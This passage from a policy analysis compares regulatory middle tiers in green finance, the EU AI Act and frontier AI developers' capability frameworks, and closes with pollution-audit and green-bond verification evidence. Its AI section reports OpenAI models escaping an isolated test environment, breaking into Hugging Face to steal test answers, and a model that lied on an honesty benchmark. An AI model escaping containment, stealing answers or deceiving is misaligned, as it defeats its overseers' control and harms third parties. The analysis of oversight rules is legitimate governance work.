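| Parliament's economic committee, September 2026 | As above, with more green investment than fossil-fuel expansion over three years |
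| Provisional agreement, November 2026 | At least 20% green investment, with a share that grows over time |

A summary by the law firm Linklaters describes the Council's test, and *ECON committee backs smaller SFDR scope* (EUbusiness, 2026), a press release from the environmental group WWF, describes the committee's. The fullest account of the final terms is *Ue, la direttiva anti-greenwashing che finisce per normalizzarlo* (Cavalli, 2026), a hostile article in an Italian newspaper. Cavalli reports that a company's plan to cut emissions may leave out emissions from customers burning its oil and gas, and that such emissions made up 89% of the sector's total in 2021.

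Suppose an oil company invests €15 billion a year, with €3 billion in solar farms, €5 billion in new oil fields and €7 billion in keeping existing fields running. It just meets the 20% test, but it would have failed the committee's test because it spends more on new fields than on solar. To pass, it would have had to move more than €1 billion from new fields to solar, a real change in the business. Under the agreed test, it only needs to increase the green share, and unless the final text sets a rate, a rise to 20.1% might be enough.

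Gas power plants that meet the Taxonomy's transitional criteria may also count towards the 20%, unless the final text excludes them. If they count, a company could use the Taxonomy's transitional category, itself a middle tier, to qualify for another middle tier.

Some companies may already qualify without changing anything. *EU countries want oil exploration to be classed as green investment* (Gros, June 2026) named TotalEnergies as a company that could appear in sustainable investment funds. Cavalli cites a later calculation by Politico that both TotalEnergies and the Spanish company Repsol might meet the agreed test on their 2025 accounts. If the largest candidates already meet the threshold, it gives them no reason to improve. Cavalli also cites a document, seen by Politico, in which Italy and France called Parliament's condition a red line.

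Negotiators reached the agreement on 19 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026), but Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt it before it becomes law. Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026), a Turkish news report, says the rules keep the 70% minimum and will apply two years after publication, so probably from early 2029.

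The worry about crowding is about the lowest category, ESG basics. Urgewald sorted today's funds into the three proposed categories by name and estimated what each category would have to sell. Sustainable funds would have to sell another €2.7 billion in fossil-fuel investments, and transition funds €2.3 billion. ESG basics funds could keep more than €100 billion in companies that are expanding fossil-fuel production or have no adequate date for leaving coal. That total is far larger than the €17 billion in ESMA's study because it covers more companies, and probably more funds. Urgewald based its estimates on the Commission's proposal, so the transition figure is now out of date.

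Managers are likely to crowd into ESG basics, given their past behaviour, including their retreat from dark to light green in 2022. They would get a recognised label containing "ESG", the letters customers know best, in return for excluding some coal companies. In terms of the opening example, ESG basics would be a middle tier that is worth nearly as much as the top one and requires very little.

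Legislators could also limit the other way of avoiding the rules, which managers used when the naming rules were introduced. Eurosif (2026), an association of sustainable investors, reports that the committee wanted stronger disclaimers on funds that mention ESG matters without belonging to a category, and a ban on sustainability terms in the names and marketing of professional funds that opt out of the regulation.

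### Bonds whose issuers set their own targets

Sustainability-linked bonds are a similar middle tier in the bond market. Green bond issuers promise to spend the money on green projects. With a sustainability-linked bond, the issuer can spend the money on anything but promises to meet a target, such as cutting emissions by 30%, and pays more interest if it misses. The usual penalty is a quarter of a percentage point a year. The issuer chooses both the target and when it will be tested.

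Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for ten years and investors accept 0.1 points less interest because of the promise. The company saves €1 million a year, or €10 million in all. If it fails the test at the end of year seven, it pays an extra €2.5 million in each of the last three years, or €7.5 million in all, and still comes out €2.5 million ahead. If it has the right to repay the bond early, it can do so after the test and avoid most of the penalty.

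Kölbel and Lambillon (2022) compared sustainability-linked bonds with similar ordinary bonds and found that the interest saving exceeded the largest possible penalty for most issuers. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), at the World Bank, found that some issuers reduced their exposure to the penalty by combining late test dates with rights to repay early. Issuers can still incur the penalty. The Italian utility Enel emitted 160 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023, missing its target of 148, and had to pay more interest on its bonds. An issuer that sets an easy target avoids that risk.

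### The case for having a middle

Without a middle tier, a steelmaker or cement company that cannot become green for 15 years has no label to work towards, and funds that want a label have a reason to sell its shares. Selling the shares does not change the company's emissions. Environmental Finance's *Can a new SFDR category solve the EU's transition finance problem?* reports the concern that barring companies with plans for new fossil-fuel production from transition funds would conflict with other EU aims. Proskauer, a law firm, describes a choice between excluding companies that are still expanding and supporting them if a credible plan might cut emissions in the real economy.

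Some evidence suggests that transition funds invest differently from other green funds. ESMA's *Emerging trends in transition fund strategies* (2025) examined 121 actively managed funds with about €30 billion in assets. Compared with other environmental and ESG funds, they held more shares in energy-intensive industries and in companies with targets validated against climate science. InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* reports that in June 2024, funds with "environment", "transition" or "impact" in their names held on average at least four times as much in green companies as in fossil-fuel ones. Share funds with "ESG" in their names held more in fossil-fuel companies.

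Their promises are less impressive. ESMA read the legal documents of the 42 largest transition funds and found that all of them defined their ambition by what the portfolio would contain. Only 43% also aimed to change the real economy, for example by lowering emissions at the companies they own. A fund that promises a cleaner portfolio can deliver it by selling its holdings in a polluting company to another investor, which ESMA's researchers call "paper decarbonisation".

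A middle tier is therefore justified when the companies in it are changing, and the entry test has to identify those companies. Eurosif objected to the 20% rule on this ground, since a company can make one isolated green investment and keep expanding elsewhere.

### What kept middle tiers from filling up

The schemes differ most in when middle-tier status ends, who confirms that a case qualifies, and what a firm must do to enter the tier or stay in it.

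| Middle tier | End date | Proof at entry | Rule on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants in the EU Taxonomy | Permit by 2030, clean fuel by 2035 | Independent verifier, every year | Must replace a coal or oil plant |
| Captive coal plants in Indonesia | 2050 | Plan to cut emissions | 35% cut within ten years |
| "Transition" fund names | None | Manager's own documents | None beyond notice to investors |
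| Sustainability-linked bonds | Chosen by the issuer | Target chosen by the issuer | Small penalty for failure |
| Exemptions under the AI Act filter | None | Provider's own assessment | None |

Of these, the gas criteria make it hardest to stay in the middle tier indefinitely, because they combine all three features. An end date alone does little if it is decades away, as in Indonesia. Proof at entry probably matters most where the firm controls how its case is described, since an end date does not stop the wrong cases from getting in.

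Few additional fossil-fuel holdings ended up under "transition" names, even though those names required no end date or outside proof. The requirement for a measurable path may have deterred some managers, but they also had the easier option of using "Screened", which carried no conditions. A middle tier can stay small because it is strict or because firms have found an easier way around it, and a regulator who counts only the tier's members cannot tell which.

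### The AI Act's unacknowledged middle tier

The AI Act has no amber category between unlisted and high-risk systems, but systems that are on its high-risk list and exempted under its filter effectively form one. They have more paperwork than unlisted systems and far fewer duties than high-risk ones.

The comparison with green finance only goes so far. A cement plant in an amber category is supposed to become cleaner, but an exempted AI system, such as software that sorts school applications by grade, is supposed to be harmless already, so an end date for the system would make no sense. It would make sense for the provider's declaration to expire, because a provider may assess a product once and then add functions every few months. Legislators could require a new declaration every two years or whenever the stated purpose changes.

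The filter also mainly takes in systems that would otherwise be high-risk. Amber labels attract companies from the tier below because the label has value to them, but no provider of an unlisted system gains by registering an exemption. Some of the systems that use the filter deserve the lighter duties, and others correspond to Company A, which could have met the full requirements but found a cheaper option.

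The exception is a provider with a doubtful case who would otherwise claim the list never covered its system. If registering an exemption is easy, that provider may prefer to do so, which gives the authority a public entry to check. This is the best argument for light paperwork, and evidence from the rules on fund names supports it. When fund managers had to meet conditions to use ESG terms, far more fossil-fuel money left the scheme than moved to its easiest group. If legislators required heavy proof to use the filter but did not examine claims that a system is unlisted, providers would have the same reason to leave.

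A movement rule avoids much of this difficulty because it applies only to systems that an authority or a customer already knows about. A provider that has sold a system as high-risk and now declares it exempt could be required to state what changed in the product, such as the removal of a scoring function, and a change of wording alone would not be enough. Honest providers would have to write only one paragraph, and the rule would have separated the 400 funds that changed only their names from those that changed their investments.

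## Basing tiers on tests of what a model can do

Training compute measures what goes into a model, and developers can now produce dangerous abilities with compute far below a fixed threshold. The alternative is to test what the model can do. A developer gives it tasks such as breaking into a practice network or correcting a failed virus experiment, compares the results with a description of dangerous ability, and assigns a level that determines the safeguards. A model that gains the ability with little compute still reaches the level. But the developer usually writes the levels, picks the tests and interprets the results, so it has more control over its own tier than a provider classifying a CV-screening tool under the AI Act.

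### How two developers define their levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat. OpenAI was still applying these definitions in September 2026.

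| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks from a general goal |
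| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI commits not to release a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Models rated High in cybersecurity also require protection during large-scale internal use against misalignment, where the model acts against its developer's intentions. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

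The process starts with automated tests, and reaching a preset score on a test signals that the model may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether it has. Company leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, originally used a stricter scheme called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement a level's safeguards in time. Anthropic dropped that design in February 2026. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASLs only describe safeguards already in place, and four capability thresholds remain.

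| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain ASL-3 protections, including filters on dangerous questions and tighter security |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| Plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
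| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and publish risk reports with outside review |

Alongside these plans, Anthropic lists stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to take alone. It still commits to delaying development in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

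### How company frameworks became legal duties

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers, identified by compute and revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Each developer still defines the risk levels in its framework and decides which one applies.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this does little to deter such companies. Gallagher wrote this for the newsletter of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments. The penalty is indeed small for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, which earns $1 million in about 26 minutes.

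In the EU, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework. For each systemic risk, the Code asks them to define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier their model has not reached, or to use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must also assign separate responsibilities for owning, monitoring, overseeing and providing assurance about risk. This could stop the team that wants to release a model from also making the final decision on its tier. The Act's turnover-based fines are also a far stronger deterrent than California's penalty.

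Developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) for California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The new framework sets three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. Its top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical tier, but it does not list required safeguards for each tier or repeat the promise to halt development. OpenAI says only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it decides what is acceptable.

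Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as having risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Developers have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents. For example, California's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, is much lower than OpenAI's. Still, a developer can put its most detailed promises in the voluntary document and its vaguest ones in the document that authorities enforce.

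### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not implementing the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. Its Safety Advisory Group had concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked this ability, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it.

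The framework's text gives some support to both sides. Its list of safeguards for High cyber ability includes misalignment protection for large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy. But the next column describes the risk that an autonomous model with strong hacking skills could escape OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI reads the safeguards as a response to that particular risk.

The Midas Project's reading is more natural, since the requirement appears without a condition in the requirements column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 text, had also treated cybersecurity as the category that triggers misalignment safeguards. OpenAI may always have intended the narrower rule, but it published the clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. A developer that interprets an unclear rule when a product is ready to ship has a strong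 reason to choose the less demanding reading.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. A similar complaint might be harder to bring now, because the legal document OpenAI has since published does not list these safeguards by level. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary framework.

### Did the escaped models reach Critical?

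In July 2026 several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

In a second Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), several safety advocates said this appeared to meet the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether OpenAI disputed that. The company did not answer directly and said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers.

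The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical but admitted the wording left room for argument. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones the models used were severe enough. The framework also does not define how well defended a "hardened" target must be. In August, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but did not mention the unreleased model by name.

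Outsiders had little evidence to settle the matter, and the law did not require developers to provide more. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that developers must tell the state only about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A developer might break no reporting rule by keeping quiet about an escape, even though an escape can be the best available evidence that the developer has set a model's level too low.

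### Choosing the tests and the cut-off

A written threshold such as "automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets" means little until someone chooses tests for it. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used three: professional hacking-contest problems, a set of real web-application flaws (CVE-Bench), and simulated networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls good results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

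If a model must pass every test to reach a higher level, a developer can keep it at the lower level by making one test harder. OpenAI changed its cyber tests in several releases between April 2025 and February 2026, adding network scenarios and replacing easy contest problems. Better models need harder tests, so these changes may all have been justified, and they did not prevent the High rating in February. But they make it hard for outsiders to compare models' levels.

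Small differences in results can also matter. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which chance could produce. The two models also tied on the contest problems. If a few attempts can decide a tier, a developer can get the tier it wants by rerunning a test until it likes the score.

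When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success. This rule works against gaming because training a model to refuse dangerous questions does not lower its measured ability. More generally, a model's test results may understate what it can do.

The developer also decides which model a set of results covers. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documents, and Gallagher suspects that Deep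 Think had already been running on that model. Apple's three browsers raised the same problem of where one product ends and another begins.

Elon Musk's company xAI did publish a cut-off. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. That could reflect real work on honesty or just enough work to get under the limit, and one result is not enough to tell which. But because xAI had published a number, outsiders could see that one model exceeded the limit and another came just under it, whereas the argument over Hugging Face was about what "all severity levels" meant.

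### When the tests stop helping

Test scores stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's newest model at the time, Astra, scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra's final rating relied partly on experts, who watched the model break through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system.

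Anthropic has had similar trouble assessing AI research ability. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Because it did not want to rely on those judgements alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as crossing the threshold would have required.

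Subjective judgement matters more when a higher level would burden the company heavily. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors continued. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls, but his account illustrates the incentive at a notch. Staff have a reason to find that a model falls short of a threshold if crossing it could stop the company's main product.

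### Rewriting the threshold

A developer that writes its own levels can also change them, and much can depend on the wording. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI's own contribution to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this refers to progress itself, not to researchers' productivity. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain. Researchers who worked twice as fast would probably not achieve that.

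In July, Anthropic narrowed its reading of the threshold again. Suppose progress would have slowed to fourfold a year without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them. The tools have more than doubled the gain, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. The argument is sensible, but the change can also delay mandatory outside review. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if a model crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that oversees the company can still request a review at any time.

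The larger rewrite in February removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must disclose the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the competitor.

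Revisions can also correct honest mistakes. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had used weak methods in some other tests. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the short deadline had led to rushed work. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a rule was impractical or merely inconvenient, particularly when the company that reports the problem also chooses the remedy.

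### Choosing the stricter level

Developers have sometimes assigned a higher level than their evidence required. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The clearest case is Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, prompted by both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It confirmed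 the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI spent time and computing power because of these decisions, which is evidence against the view that developers always choose the lightest level they can defend. But a strict label is less of a burden if it delays a release by weeks instead of preventing it. Customers also learn from a High or Critical rating that a model is unusually capable, and some will pay for that.

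The rating also left OpenAI to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cyber protections, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced functions, and concluded that the risk was low enough for release. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. A developer could therefore accept the strict level and still reduce its consequences by setting an easy standard for its own safeguards.

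OpenAI reached the Critical rating through its own investigation. In August it had said it would also work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities.

### What would make a capability tier checkable

Fixing the tests in advance would stop a developer from choosing them after seeing the results. Anthropic dropped this approach in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand, and Astra's perfect score shows that tests do need replacing. A regulator could allow replacements if the developer runs the old and new tests on both the old and new models and reports all four results. If the newer model looks less dangerous relative to its predecessor on the new test than on the old one, the regulator can ask why. The developer should also register the number of attempts, so that it cannot keep rerunning a test.

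Published cut-offs would let outsiders see a breach, as they did with xAI. The test questions should stay secret, because a model could otherwise learn them in training. Developers have a reason to score just below a published cut-off, so it should be set somewhat below the level of ability that causes concern. It should also allow for chance variation in scores. With 102 attempts, a regulator could treat any score within about six points of the cut-off as a crossing unless the developer ran more attempts and showed that the model was below it. Safeguards need cut-offs too, or a developer could rate a model honestly and then approve weak protection for it.

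Outside testers could check a developer's results by repeating its tests. They would need the version of the model without safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. OpenAI promises third-party capability tests only when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available and feasible. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of developers' compliance from 2030, according to an Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them. Some developers have since let in outside assessors voluntarily.

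Outside testers should examine models that developers have placed below a threshold as well as those above it, because a developer that understates a model's ability has no reason to invite testers in. If testers work only on models already labelled dangerous, they will repeat New York City's mistake of inspecting only the employers that had come forward.

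## Requiring verified claims

A verified claim is a label that counts only after someone other than the firm has checked it. Accountants, certifiers and safety inspectors have long done this work, usually paid by the firm they check. A checker who finds problems may lose the customer to a more lenient rival. An experiment with factories in India measured how much this arrangement distorts the results and what happens when the checker no longer depends on the firm.

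### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The written safeguards looked strict. For example, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

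*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that the safeguards were not working even before the experiment began. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors could not have been taking all the readings they reported.

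The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
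- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. This let the researchers compare reported and independent readings in both groups.

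Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract least attention. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Many of these auditors changed only the reported numbers, unlike the American carmakers that modified their cars to get just above a fuel-economy threshold.

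The new system cut the rate of false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%, though auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in 2010. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the firms reported more honestly at plants under the new system, so better auditors cannot explain the result.

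Plants also polluted less once their audits were more honest. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

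Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. According to its own records, the regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. Likewise, an accurate finding that an AI system is in the wrong tier will do little if the authority never follows it up.

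Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they call both figures tentative.

The sample was too small to test each of the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts support one another. Without re-measurement, auditors could have kept the higher fees or passed them back to the plant, and re-measurement would have been less effective if plants could still pick an auditor known for leniency. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for combining auditor independence with checks on auditors' work, and weaker evidence for either alone. It also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

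About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, and the dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to submit one. Better auditors cannot solve this problem, and they would not help with AI systems that providers never register.

### Who pays the reviewer of a green bond

Green bonds also rely on reviewers whom the issuer pays, with better results. Most issuers buy a second-party opinion from a specialist firm or rating agency on whether the plan for spending the money fits voluntary market principles. Certification is stricter, because a verifier checks the bond against a fixed standard, such as the one set by the non-profit Climate Bonds Initiative. Self-labelled bonds have neither a second-party opinion nor certification.

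Investors seem to value the checks. Caroline Flammer's *Corporate Green Bonds* (2021) found that share prices rose more after a company announced a green bond if a third party had certified the bond. Hyun, Park and Tian (2020) found no reliable interest saving on green bonds in general, but issuers saved about 0.06 percentage points with an external review and about 0.15 with a Climate Bonds certificate. On a €500 million bond, the larger saving is worth €750,000 a year.

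These comparisons probably overstate what certification achieves. Companies with good projects pass reviews more easily, so certified bonds may have been greener from the start. Reviewers must also satisfy investors, not just the issuer, since an opinion that investors distrust is of little use. Gujarat's auditors did not face this pressure, because the regulator considered their reports unreliable and hardly read them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can restrain auditors in markets with a few well-known firms, but they cite the credit ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that reputation is not enough. AI providers that want a lighter tier are closer to the Gujarat plants than to bond issuers, because their customers may also gain from a lenient assessor.

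Under the European Green Bond Standard, in use since December 2024, issuers hire their own reviewers, but the reviewers are under public supervision. According to *Green Shoots?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, issuers must invest the proceeds in line with the EU Taxonomy, publish a prospectus approved by a national authority, and report before and after the sale. An external reviewer examines the reports. Since 21 June 2026 all reviewers have had to be fully registered with ESMA, according to the Florence School of Banking and Finance's *The EU Green Bond Standard after its first year*.

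Uptake is small but growing. The industry association AFME's *Sustainable Finance Report* (2026) counts 26 such bonds in 2025, worth €19.2 billion, or 7.8% of all green bonds issued in the EU. In the first quarter of 2026, AFME found nine, worth €10.4 billion, or 12%. AFME's *ESG Finance Report Q2 2026* (2026) counts 29 in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025.

IEEFA, an energy-finance research institute, reports in *EU Green Bond Standard* (2026) that the standard covered only a small fraction of the investment companies report as aligned with the Taxonomy. Demand is not the obstacle, since the report also finds that investors ordered more than was on offer in every sale. The Florence School thinks the first issuers were those that could comply cheaply because they were large or already had qualifying projects. An issuer that finds the standard too costly can still sell an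 ordinary green bond.

A strict voluntary label can therefore be credible and still leave most of the market unchecked. This problem would be worse in AI. A provider that would have classified its system correctly anyway might buy a certificate to reassure customers, but one with a doubtful case can claim the lighter tier without buying one. To catch that provider, legislators would have to require the check before a system could qualify for the lighter tier.

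### The fate of the Green Claims Directive

In March 2023, the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive that would have required companies to have their environmental advertising claims verified by an accredited independent body before using them. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, Parliament and the Council had settled their positions by mid-2024 and planned a third round of negotiations for 23 June 2025.

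Three days before that meeting, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. *European Commission Announces Intention to Withdraw EU Green Claims Directive Proposal* (2025), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the announcement to a letter from the centre-right EPP, the largest group in Parliament, which called the procedures "overly complex". The Commission's stated reason was that negotiators might extend the rules to around 30 million micro-enterprises (Euronews, 2025).

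The proposal then stayed on the Commission's list of pending laws for more than a year. In its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), the European Commission said it would withdraw proposals that lacked support from Parliament and the Council. The Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026) reports that the Green Claims Directive is among them and welcomes the decision on behalf of retailers, who had feared a heavy administrative burden.

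The objection about scale was reasonable, but legislators could have met it by exempting the smallest firms. If each of 30 million micro-enterprises had paid €500 to verify a single claim, the total cost would have been €15 billion, much of it for claims that mislead few people. The Commission instead dropped the proposal, which also freed large companies from any duty to have their claims verified in advance.

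A narrower EU consumer directive survives, and since 27 September 2026 it has barred companies from selling products with generic claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" that they cannot back up. It also bars sustainability labels unless a public authority created them or they are based on a certification scheme that uses independent third parties to check compliance. Gros (2026) points out in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies still have no clear way to prove that a claim is true.

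Companies will probably replace general claims with specific ones. A detergent maker that can no longer print "eco-friendly" can print "bottle made from 50% recycled plastic" without a verifier's approval. The specific claim may make a product look good even if it is harmful in other ways, but a competitor or consumer group can test the claim.

The AI Act filter could adopt this idea with very little effort. The claim that a system "performs a preparatory task" is as hard to test as "eco-friendly", but a customer or an inspector can use the product to disprove the claim that it "does not score, rank or group applicants". If the registration form required one testable claim like this for each exemption, outsiders could do some of the verification.

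### Which AI systems need an outside assessment

The AI Act already requires outside assessment of some high-risk systems, but Article 43 lets providers assess their own compliance for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. Software that ranks job applicants, scores exams or evaluates creditworthiness needs no outside assessor.

The exception is biometrics, which covers systems that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards may assess its own biometric system. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has approved to do such assessments. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. The harmonised standards are late, and if they do not arrive before the duties start in December 2027, many biometric providers will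 need an outside assessment.

AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law. For example, most medical software that influences treatment already needs approval from a notified body, which will check the AI Act's requirements at the same time.

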